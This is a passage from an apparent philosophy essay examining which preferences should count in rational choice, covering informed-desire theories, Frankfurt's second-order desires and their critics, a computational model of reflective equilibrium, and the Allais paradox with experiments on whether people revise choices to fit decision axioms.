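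He also argues that idealising often fails to solve the problems it is meant to solve. A weak-willed man may know everything about dentistry and still prefer to stay at home with a rotting tooth. Nor does full information guarantee stability. Brandt himself had given up the desire theory of welfare by 1982 because people's desires change. Heathwood's example is a man who has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday and, a week before it, comes to want easy listening. Some philosophers hoped that informed desires would not shift like this, but Heathwood sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing his intrinsic preferences. The man could know all there is to know about both kinds of music throughout. (Which of his preferences should then count is a separate question.)

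A person's informed desires can also be for things that the actual person would not enjoy. Heathwood's dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), calls one version of this objection the argument from unwanted ideal lives. If Ines had a complete musical education, she might want to spend every evening at the opera, but without one she would be bored there. Railton's adviser could recognise this and recommend something else, but the simpler versions cannot allow for it because they transfer the informed person's own preferences to the actual one.

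### Informed preferences and underlying reasons

Some of these difficulties disappear if rational choice is based on a person's reasons instead of their informed reactions to each option. Ines wants time with her father. She can use facts to find out which job would give her more of it, without going through an exercise that might change how much she wants it. Gibbard's diner could do the same, since he likes conversation and the facts about digestion don't make it worse. Neither of them needs to hold many lives in mind at once, because they can apply a criterion to one option at a time.

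The weights are more vulnerable to Sobel's and Rosati's objections. To decide how much mastering her profession matters compared with her father's company, Ines needs some idea of what each is like, and the order in which she experiences them may affect her answer. The objections apply on a smaller scale here, because comparing two parts of one life is far easier than comparing every life she could lead.

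Heathwood's point about change applies in full, since an informed person can come to care about different things. Enoch's challenge applies only in part, because working out which job satisfies a reason Ines already has involves no idealisation. But if the basis includes only the reasons she would stand by after reflection, a theorist has to explain why reflection gives them authority. Sobel's answer covers cases where she has misunderstood what she wants, but not a reason that she understands perfectly and would drop after a month of thinking.

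The drinker is a problem for both kinds of basis. His craving is intrinsic, he knows the facts, and the craving may be as stable as anything else about him, so requiring preferences to be informed or stable does not exclude it. If he objects to the craving, his objection is probably that he wishes he did not have it.

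## Is it enough that a person wants to have the preference?

Another way to select among a person's preferences is an endorsement test, under which a preference counts only if the person, on considering it, wants to have it and to act on it. The drinker's craving fails this test because he wishes he did not crave alcohol, although it passes Brandt's test because it persists when he considers the facts.

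Endorsement can change a choice even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the hospital guarantees Ines the promotion, so that its job is worth 50 to her and the clinic's is worth 55. She then notices that she would enjoy being envied by the people she trained with, which adds 10 to the hospital's total. She is right that they would envy her and that she would enjoy it, but she dislikes this desire and doesn't want it to decide where she works. The hospital wins by 60 to 55 if the desire counts, but the clinic wins by 55 to 50 if only endorsed desires count.

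### Wanting a different desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such cases famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He called a desire about your own desires a second-order desire. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want to act on it by taking the drug. Frankfurt therefore introduced a narrower term, "second-order volition", for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

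An unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stop, and wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that this addict "identifies" with the desire to stop and can describe the craving as "a force other than his own". An addict whom Frankfurt calls a wanton may have the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. A willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

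Frankfurt was writing about free will, and his addicts give mixed results when endorsement is used to decide which preferences count in rational choice. The test excludes the unwilling addict's craving but keeps the willing addict's, however much harm the drug does. It excludes both of the wanton's desires, because he endorses neither. Most people neither endorse nor reject their preference for tea over coffee, so a defender of the test would probably have to count every preference that the person does not reject.

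*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) bases an account of value on a similar idea. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drugged daze but wishes he didn't does not value it. The ideal conditions include imagining the thing as fully as possible, so Lewis combines endorsement with a kind of full information. He concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had been differently disposed.

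People can also want to have a desire for reasons that have little to do with the thing desired. Ines has such a second-order desire if the millionaire will pay her to want to count blades of grass. The philosopher Elijah Millgram described a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras his company sells, because liking them helps him sell. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers why he came to like them and doesn't act on the preference. Lewis's definition works only if it excludes people who want a desire because having it benefits them.

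### The smoker's two rankings

In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey discussed a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. According to Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, this was the first formal illustration of such a case. With S for smoking, A for abstaining and ≻ for "is preferred to", the smoker's preferences are

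S ≻ A, and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

His two statements are consistent because the first compares two things he could do, and the second compares two states of mind he could be in. He would contradict himself if he ranked smoking both above and below abstaining. Jeffrey's decision theory can represent both statements because it assigns desirabilities to propositions, and "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition just as "I smoke" is.

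Some invented numbers show how the two rankings fit together:

| | He smokes | He abstains |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | 6 | 2 |
| He prefers abstaining | 0 | 10 |

The smoker knows he prefers smoking, so today he is in the top row, where smoking is worth 6 and abstaining only 2. To rank the two preferences, he must work out how he would behave with each. Suppose he always smokes if he prefers to, so that preference is worth 6. Suppose also that if he preferred abstaining, he would manage it 80% of the time. That preference would then be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. So he is consistent in wanting to prefer abstaining, and would be at any chance of acting on that preference above 60%.

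If his only decision today is whether to light a cigarette, lighting it is the better choice on these numbers. His second-order preference matters when he can try to change his tastes. Suppose taking a course lowers his utility by 1 unit and has a 70% chance of giving him the preference he wants. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 6.4, slightly more than the 6 he gets by carrying on as he is.

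Someone who thinks the second-order preference should govern will object that the smoker wishes he did not have the preference in the top row. They may tell him to use the bottom row, where abstaining scores 10 and smoking scores 0, and to put the cigarette down now. That calculation is consistent too. Decision theory represents the smoker's conflict accurately, but he still has to decide which row to use, just as Ines had to decide between pay and her considered reasons.

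Observing his choices would not settle the matter either. Ji models a person who has an ideal ranking of options, v, and judges each choice against some reference option on the same menu:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here x is the chosen option, A is now the menu and r(A) is the reference. In the simplest version, the person cares only about what the choice expresses, not about its consequences. If v is 10 for abstaining and 4 for smoking, then abstaining scores 6 and smoking scores 0 when the reference is smoking. When the reference is abstaining, abstaining scores 0 and smoking scores −6. Abstaining leads by 6 either way, so the person abstains, as would someone who simply preferred abstaining. Ji concludes that second-order preferences have no distinctive effect on behaviour while the menu stays fixed.

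They can have an effect when the menu changes. If there are no cigarettes in the house, abstaining scores 0, because the person gives nothing up. Someone whose reference is smoking would rather have a packet within reach and refuse it, which scores 6. Someone whose reference is abstaining can only lose by having the packet there.

### Why trust the higher desire?

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised what is still the main objection to Frankfurt's account. The unwilling addict has a craving and a second desire, that the craving not determine what he does. The second desire does not obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. If it has authority because the addict endorses it, he needs a third-order desire to endorse it, a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on.

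Frankfurt had already answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making a "decisive commitment" to one of them. Watson called this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to ask whether the person wants to have that desire too. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure".

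He then compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone who has added up the same figures several times can decide that no more checking is needed. That decision isn't arbitrary, but the person makes it because they are confident they have found the right total, which doesn't depend on when they stop. If only the person's attitude to a desire makes it right, it is unclear what more checking could have found.

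Frankfurt later proposed that a person identifies with a desire by being satisfied with it, meaning they have no tendency to change it. Satisfaction is not another desire, so it needs no further endorsement. Peeters accepts that both proposals stop the regress, but not that they explain what makes someone a person. Both proposals have a similar weakness as a basis for rational choice, because someone may have no tendency to change a desire only because they are exhausted or depressed.

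Watson's own account replaces second-order desires with values. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing so, and Watson argues that he should give the urge no positive weight when deciding what to do. The urge differs from a desire that the person values but finds outweighed. A man who chooses celibacy may think he is giving up something good, but if he thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, he may see no loss at all.

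Watson allows that a desire can give someone a reason to act even if they reject it, because leaving it unsatisfied is painful. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and "tranquilizers, or cold showers" would do that as well as satisfying it would. If Jeffrey's smoker is troubled by the discomfort of craving, a nicotine patch might relieve it without a cigarette.

Watson thinks that people making decisions mostly consider which action is worth doing, and only occasionally which desire they want to have. This avoids the regress, because a judgement that something is worth doing is not another desire that needs approval. The drawback is that the judgement may be wrong. Followers of Hume cannot adopt Watson's answer, because they deny that there is any fact for such a judgement to get right or wrong.

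A comparison with belief also counts against giving authority to second-order desires. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) points out that Frankfurt's account is hard to extend to beliefs, since wanting to hold a belief doesn't seem to make it one's own. The desire doesn't support the belief either. If Ines wants to believe that her father is well, that is no evidence that he is. A Humean can answer that beliefs have to fit the facts and desires don't, but that doesn't explain why a second-order desire would have authority.

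### Endorsement from upbringing or pressure

Even if the regress stopped at the second level, a person's endorsements could have little authority because of where they came from. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, gives the example of the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth. They may want the desires they have and act on them without conflict. Watson concedes that the problem also affects his own account, presumably because a state that can instil desires can also instil values.

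Pressure can also make people want to be rid of a harmless desire. In *Wanting to Want*, Alicorn describes Larry, who is attracted to men and wishes he weren't. One reader commented that Larry's wish comes from moral confusion and a fear of behaving badly. The same reader imagined a different Larry, who lives where there are very few gay or bisexual men and can't afford to move. He wants to be attracted to women because it would be easier to find a partner. Both men have the same second-order desire, but the first would probably lose it if he stopped thinking that homosexuality was wrong, and the second would lose it if he could move to a city.

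The addict may be a misleading example, because most people already think that taking heroin is bad. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) reverses the case with Sandra, who has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it. Knobe reports that people generally see a good desire like this aversion as part of someone's true self, even when the person rejects it.

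In a more neutral case, Sandra keeps reading about one university subject late at night, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. According to Knobe, most people see her true self in the late-night reading. Such intuitions are about what is deepest in a person, which may not be what they should act on. But they weaken the case for endorsement, because much of its appeal came from the example of the addict.

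### The student who quit

Considered judgements, like second-order desires, are open to challenge. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that acting against one's best judgement can sometimes be more rational than following it.

Her example is Emily, who has always judged that she should take a PhD in chemistry. Once in the programme, she becomes restless and sad and finds it hard to work. The research doesn't use her main talents and requires others she lacks, and the students who enjoy it are very unlike her. She notices all this, and it makes her unhappy. But she leaves it out when she deliberates about her career, because she is afraid to question a decision that has shaped her life, and she keeps concluding that she should stay. One day she acts on her feelings and leaves, calling herself lazy and feeling a relief she can't explain.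 Years later, she recognises what had been bothering her and thinks her mistake was staying so long.

Arpaly's argument depends on what caused Emily to leave. Given everything Emily believed and wanted, she had good reasons to go, and her feelings were a response to those reasons. If the work had suited her, she would not have been restless. Her judgement that she should stay was a single belief that ignored much of what she knew. When she left, she acted on feelings that were better supported than her judgement, although she was still irrational in one respect, since she believed she was doing the wrong thing. If she had left because of an illness that would have made any course seem pointless, she would deserve no credit for responding to her reasons.

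An endorsement test gives the wrong result here. Emily wanted to want a career in chemistry and disapproved of her wish to leave, so the test excludes that wish and implies that she should stay.

One could reply that Emily had not reflected well enough, and that with better reflection she would have endorsed leaving, as she eventually did. This saves a test based on what people would endorse after ideal reflection, but it judges her reflection by whether it took account of her talents and unhappiness. Both counted against staying before she reflected on them, and reflection could only help her see that.

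Another worry is that the example is no use as advice. Emily couldn't have followed an instruction to ignore her judgement when it was mistaken, because she didn't know it was mistaken. Arpaly accepts this, and distinguishes an account of what makes actions rational from a manual for rational agents. Still, Emily could have treated her months of restlessness as evidence and asked what was causing it. Ines could do the same if she kept concluding that she should take the hospital job but kept putting off the phone call.

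### Policies or reasons

The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts Watson's point that a higher-order desire has no special authority just because of its level, and bases authority instead on the role an attitude plays over time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he assigns this role to self-governing policies, which are commitments to treat, or not to treat, certain desires as reasons when deliberating. Ines might adopt a policy of never giving weight to other people's envy. It would apply to this job, the next one and the car she buys, and it would connect her decisions now with those she made last year. Bratman thinks such connections help make someone the same person over time, which is why the policy can represent her own standpoint in a way that a passing desire can't, provided it doesn't conflict with her other policies.

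This stops the regress without an arbitrary commitment. It also explains why it matters whether Ines has held her view about envy for years or only since that morning. But Emily's plan to become a chemist had also organised her life for years, and that was largely why she couldn't question it. Larry could live his whole life by a policy of giving no weight to his attraction to men. Bratman is explaining what it takes for people to govern themselves, and people can govern themselves badly. Having a long-standing policy gives a person some reason not to reconsider every question daily, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is good.

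The other main reply, which fits Watson's and Arpaly's accounts, is that a desire's authority comes from reasons, whatever its level. The unwilling addict should resist the craving because the drug is harming his health and driving away his friends, and he cares about both. His wish to lose the craving is a sign that he has noticed this. On this view, a second-order desire is useful evidence when it responds to such reasons, and very weak evidence when it comes from fear or a millionaire's offer.

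So wanting to have a preference is not enough to make it "reflectively endorsed" in any sense that matters. The phrase is more useful if it means the person would keep the preference after weighing what counts for and against the thing preferred, including anything they first noticed through their feelings. In that sense, the drinker's craving is not endorsed if he cares more about his family than about anything drink gives him. A willing addict's craving could be endorsed if everything he cares about really favoured the drug.

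Ines also needs more than distaste to exclude her desire for her old classmates to envy her. She might find that she would think less of a friend who chose a job for that reason, or that she really wants her classmates' respect. If her only objection to the desire is that her parents taught her to be modest, she should probably keep the 10 points.

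## When principles and particular preferences conflict, which should give way?

When people weigh the reasons for and against an option, they may find that a principle they accept conflicts with a preference they still have. Suppose Ines thinks free evenings are worth more to her than an extra £3,000 a year, but she would take a particular night job over a day job that pays £3,000 less and seems otherwise the same. She could give up the principle, change her mind about the night job, or look for a difference between the jobs that she has not yet put into words.

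Nelson Goodman discussed a similar problem about logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He held that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. Neither always gives way, and he thought the two justify each other once they agree. Rawls later brought this method into ethics and named it "reflective equilibrium", as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024).

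In the case of preferences, the principles are a person's general reasons and their weights, and the judgements are mostly rankings of particular options, though they can be general too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that judgements are the views a person actually holds, at any level of generality, while principles are an attempt to represent those views. Ines's conviction that other people's envy should not decide where she works is a judgement in this sense, although it covers many choices.

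In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts only their principles and judgements to fit each other. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes background theories, such as findings about memory or probability. If Ines formed her preference for the night post while reading a letter that opened with the salary, psychologists' findings about attention give her a reason to distrust that preference. She would not have found this reason by comparing the preference with her principle.

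### A model with scores

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic and the logical relations between them. The person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

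fit = 1 − (penalties ÷ N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments dropped or reversed ÷ N)²

N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Fit, which Beisbart and colleagues call "account", measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or leaves out adds 1 penalty point, and each implication the person has not accepted adds 0.3. Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. Faithfulness penalizes departures from the person's initial commitments, but not the addition of new ones.

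The total is a weighted sum of fit, systematicity and faithfulness. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give these weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total with the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes.

Suppose Ines considers three pairs of jobs. In each pair, one job leaves her evenings free and the other pays £3,000 more. She prefers the free evenings in the first two pairs and the money in the third, where the choice is between the day post and the night post. The two candidate principles are "evenings first" and "pay first". Each implies which job to prefer in all three pairs, and each implies that the other principle is false. The three preferences and two principles give five sentences in total.

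"Evenings first" contradicts one of her rankings, which adds a penalty of 1 point. It also implies two sentences she has not yet accepted, the principle itself and the falsity of its rival, and each adds a penalty of 0.3. Its fit is therefore 1 − (1.6 ÷ 5)² = 0.90.

| Theory | Fit | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings first | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Pay first | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.905 |
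| Her three rankings as separate principles | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.907 |

She adopts "evenings first", which has a higher total than any other theory, and then revises her commitments. If she accepts the principle and reverses her third ranking, fit rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.96 and the total is 0.996. If she instead keeps that ranking as an exception, fit is 0.96, faithfulness is 1 and the total is 0.986. She therefore reverses the ranking and now prefers the day post. Another round changes nothing, so the process stops.

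This result depends on the weights. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.35 and fit only 0.1, Ines would still adopt the principle, but she would also keep the ranking that contradicts it. The process would stop there, although Beisbart and colleagues do not count this state as a reflective equilibrium because it is inconsistent. They answer Brandt's objection that the method is too conservative by saying that this depends on how much faithfulness counts, but they leave open who should set the weights.

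The result also depends on the preferences a person starts with. Suppose Ines's sister agrees with her about the first and third pairs but prefers the money in the second. By the same arithmetic, the sister adopts "pay first" and reverses her ranking of the first pair. The two women, who at first disagreed about only one pair of jobs, now disagree about all three.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the total. It can stop before reaching the best combination, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. They ran 500 simulations with seven sentences and random starting commitments, and 95% ended with the highest possible total. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88%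 and 65%. In one of their examples, the starting commitments fit two incompatible principles equally well, so the person ends up with one of them by random choice.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, model a community in which every member reaches an equilibrium, and find that the community rarely settles on a small number of them. This is worrying for anyone who hopes the method will settle moral disputes. It matters less for preferences, because Ines and her sister don't need to want the same job. Ines has more reason to worry that she might have ended up with the opposite principle if she had happened to think of three other pairs of jobs.

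The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, though Beisbart and colleagues say weights would be easy to add. If Ines is much surer about the night post than about the other two pairs, two weak preferences should not automatically override a strong one.

### The Allais problem

The best-known conflict between a principle and particular preferences comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. At a conference in Paris in 1952, he asked the American statistician Leonard Savage over lunch to make two choices between gambles. Savage had just presented the theory of expected utility that later became standard. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the version with dollar prizes that Savage later published:

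| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. In the first choice, a chance of a much larger fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so the larger prize is more attractive.

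No utility function fits both choices. If u is the utility of a prize, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000) + 0.01 × u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($500,000) + 0.89 × u($0).

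Subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($500,000),

which is the reverse of the first result. The numbers assigned to the prizes make no difference, so a person can't escape the conflict by being more cautious or greedier.

### Savage's lottery tickets

Savage did not defend his answers, and he did not give up his theory. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would produce the same four gambles:

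| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage therefore thought only about tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices then depend on whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the gift, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original answers.

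He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total would be only $2,228.41. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Dietrich and colleagues doubt that Savage made an error in the usual sense. He had not misread the gambles, and the percentages gave him all the information that matters in his own theory. People who see the percentages tend to compare a 90% chance of winning nothing with an 89% chance, which seems a trivial difference, while people who see the tickets tend to compare one losing ticket with none. Savage endorsed the preference he formed from the tickets but never explained why that comparison was the correct one.

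A defender of the original choices can say that tickets 12 to 100 do matter, because they determine whether there is a certain fortune to lose. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up $500,000 they could have had for certain. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 was already likely to win nothing before the draw. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, argues that Allais meant his example in this spirit, as a claim about what a rational and very prudent person would choose. Economists later treated it as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility.

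Expected utility theory can accommodate such a person if "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". As with the traveller Maurice's redescribed options, this is acceptable only if the person really cares about the difference.

Savage himself did not think that particular preferences must always give way to the principle. He wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory "must conscientiously study situations in which the theory seems to lead him astray", and decide in each case whether to keep the first impression or follow the theory. According to the economist Zappia, he was also willing to consider a more realistic set of axioms if his critics could supply one. This approach is in effect reflective equilibrium, though he did not call it that.

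### What other people do when they see the conflict

Savage had spent years on his theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what other people would do. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon reported an experiment in which business executives made choices that tested the axioms, considered arguments on both sides, and discussed their answers with him. He concluded that most violations were mistakes that the executives would want to correct. His conclusion is hard to assess because an executive may have agreed with the axioms during the interview to please an expert.

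In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to make the test more balanced by giving 29 people a version of the Allais problem and then an argument against the choices each had made. People who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument, and people who had followed it read Allais's. When everyone chose again, the Allais pattern was still the most common. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small.

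When researchers recently repeated this experiment with 147 people and real money, 60 of them violated the axiom at first. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to violating it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number of violations hardly changed. Among people who began with the Allais pattern, 16 switched after reading Savage's argument and 17 did not. The argument persuaded a larger share of those who had made the opposite pair of choices, which nobody defends.

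Pressure from the experimenter may explain the result here too, since each person read only one argument and may have taken it as advice. Obedience alone would not explain why 53% of those who read Savage's argument changed their choices but only 38% of those who read Allais's did, but the two groups were different people who had started from different choices. The experiment does show that a person who changes a choice after reading the case for an axiom might have changed it the other way after reading the case against.

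In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) compared people's choices with principles those people had picked themselves, rather than relying on an expert's argument. They first showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, rules that used coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or make the choice themselves. Participants then chose between actual lotteries of a kind that tends to lead people to break these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

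About 85% of people picked each of six standard axioms. To test whether people would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A". Only about 10% picked those. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had picked. In the remaining cases, they changed both or were still inconsistent afterwards. Under branch independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais problem, replacing the part that two gambles have in common should not affect which one a person prefers.

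| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| The reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Overall, when people's choices conflicted with a standard axiom, they were much more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom. With the reversed rules, they were more likely to drop the rule. People changed their choices in 47% of conflicts with standard axioms and 20% of conflicts with reversed rules, and one person could have several conflicts. If the 20% was due to obedience or confusion, the same causes could explain less than half of the 47%.

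The evidence is weaker for independence, the axiom that matters most for expected utility theory. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people, and 75% picked independence while 25% picked its reverse. But when people's choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its reverse, so their revisions are not evidence that independence had persuaded them. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices, whereas people who did worse were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop it.

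Choosing independence in the abstract also does not show that someone would put it above a particular preference. The people in this experiment accepted a rule about coloured circles without seeing the cases where it is hardest to follow. Many of them left the conflict unresolved once they saw it, perhaps because they were tired or had not understood why the rule and their choices clashed.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to find out how much risk people would want to take after thinking it over. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, showed them which of their choices conflicted with the axioms, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. An adviser has good reason to prefer a student's revised answer if the student had overlooked something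 the first time. But the procedure can't by itself distinguish those students from others who changed an answer because a researcher had pointed to it.

### Would the person want to change the choice?

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa turns this kind of experiment into a definition. In *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), he calls behavior rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it, and irrational if they do. By this definition, Savage's choice of Gamble 4 was irrational for Savage, but the same choice may have been rational for Allais, who knew the analysis well and was unmoved.

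Gilboa's definition meets both of Lumer's demands, since it lets us criticise some of a person's preferences, but only by that person's own standard. It also gives decision theorists the modest task of explaining the theory to people, which Gilboa calls preaching. The theory succeeds as a guide to choice if people then want to follow it.

The test's result may depend on which analysis people hear. In the larger repeat of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, Allais's argument persuaded some people to stop following the axiom. If that argument counts as an analysis, following expected utility theory was irrational for them. Dietrich and colleagues take Gilboa to mean an analysis based on classical decision theory. That would exclude Allais's argument, but it would also bias the test towards the classical theory. It would be fairer to present the arguments for and against the axiom and let the person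 answer each.

The definition also counts someone as rational if they stick to a choice because they did not understand the analysis. To deal with this, Mongin draws on experiments from the 1970s in which followers of Allais asked people for the reasons behind their choices as well as the choices themselves. He proposes that researchers use such answers to identify people who reason well, and give special weight to the principles those people endorse. Someone has to decide what counts as reasoning well, but that is easier to agree on than whether to choose Gamble 3 or Gamble 4. For example, supporters and critics of Savage can agree that a person who thinks Gamble 4 has a better chance of paying something than Gamble 3 has misread the problem.

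Even when a person wants to change something, Gilboa's definition doesn't determine what to change. Someone who accepts the axiom could keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage decided by asking a smaller question, whether he would give up $500,000 for the ten chances in eleven. He found that he had a preference about the eleven tickets, noticed that the other tickets made no difference, and drew his conclusion. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he did not reason from the premise that rationality required a certain preference. People can reason as he did without having heard of the axiom.

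### Agreement between bad principles and bad judgements

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that reflective equilibrium can make a prejudice seem justified. Many gamblers believe that a number is "due" if it has not come up for a while. A gambler could state this as a principle, find that it agrees perfectly with his judgements about particular spins of the wheel, and so reach equilibrium while still being wrong. Stich and Nisbett found the same fallacy in a nineteenth-century logic textbook, so a person can evidently believe it even after much reflection.

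The usual reply is that the gambler's equilibrium is only narrow. A wide equilibrium would include probability theory and the records of roulette wheels, and his principle conflicts with both. Baumberger and Brun similarly argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Beisbart and colleagues mention a version of this view in which the starting commitments must also have some credibility of their own.

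This reply works well for beliefs, because how the wheel behaves does not depend on what the gambler thinks. Preferences have no such independent check. If Larry, who wishes he were not attracted to men, accepts a principle that condemns the attraction, his principle and his wish agree. A wide equilibrium would help if his principle rests on false beliefs about gay people, or if learning how he came to hold it would make him doubt it, but not if he knew all this and still held the principle. Similarly, the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could adopt the principle that Tuesdays do not count, and his attitudes would be in equilibrium. Anyone who calls him irrational needs a standard other than agreement among his own attitudes.

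### Are verdicts about cases evidence?

Some critics think the method gets justification backwards whenever it uses a verdict about a case to support a principle. They argue that to judge that I should choose an option is to judge that the reasons favour it, so the judgement can't be a further reason to choose it. Suppose Ines feels certain that she should take the hospital post, and concludes that money must matter to her more than she thought. She has then chosen her reasons to fit the decision they were supposed to justify.

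On this view, the pull of Gamble 4 should only prompt the person to look for a reason, such as the regret of losing a guaranteed fortune, and then assess that reason separately. The pull itself isn't evidence against the independence axiom, and if no reason holds up, the person should disregard it, however strong it is. These critics accept that a strong feeling could reflect a reason the person can't yet express. But they think we should rely on such feelings only if they have proved reliable, and people rarely find out whether their verdicts about unusual decisions were correct.

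This is a sound objection to using a verdict twice, once as a conclusion and once as support for its own premises. But a principle as general as independence may seem plausible only because people have not thought of the counterexamples. Emily's months of restlessness in her chemistry programme were a better guide than the principle she was living by, though she could not have explained why at the time.

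Another reply is that Ines must weigh her reasons as well as list them. She can list them without considering any particular job, but she can hardly find out whether free evenings are worth £3,000 to her except by imagining cases and noticing what she prefers. Even comparing the evenings and the money directly, as a critic might suggest, is a judgement about a particular case with everything else left out. If she may not use such judgements, she cannot weigh her reasons, and a theory based on those reasons could seldom recommend anything.

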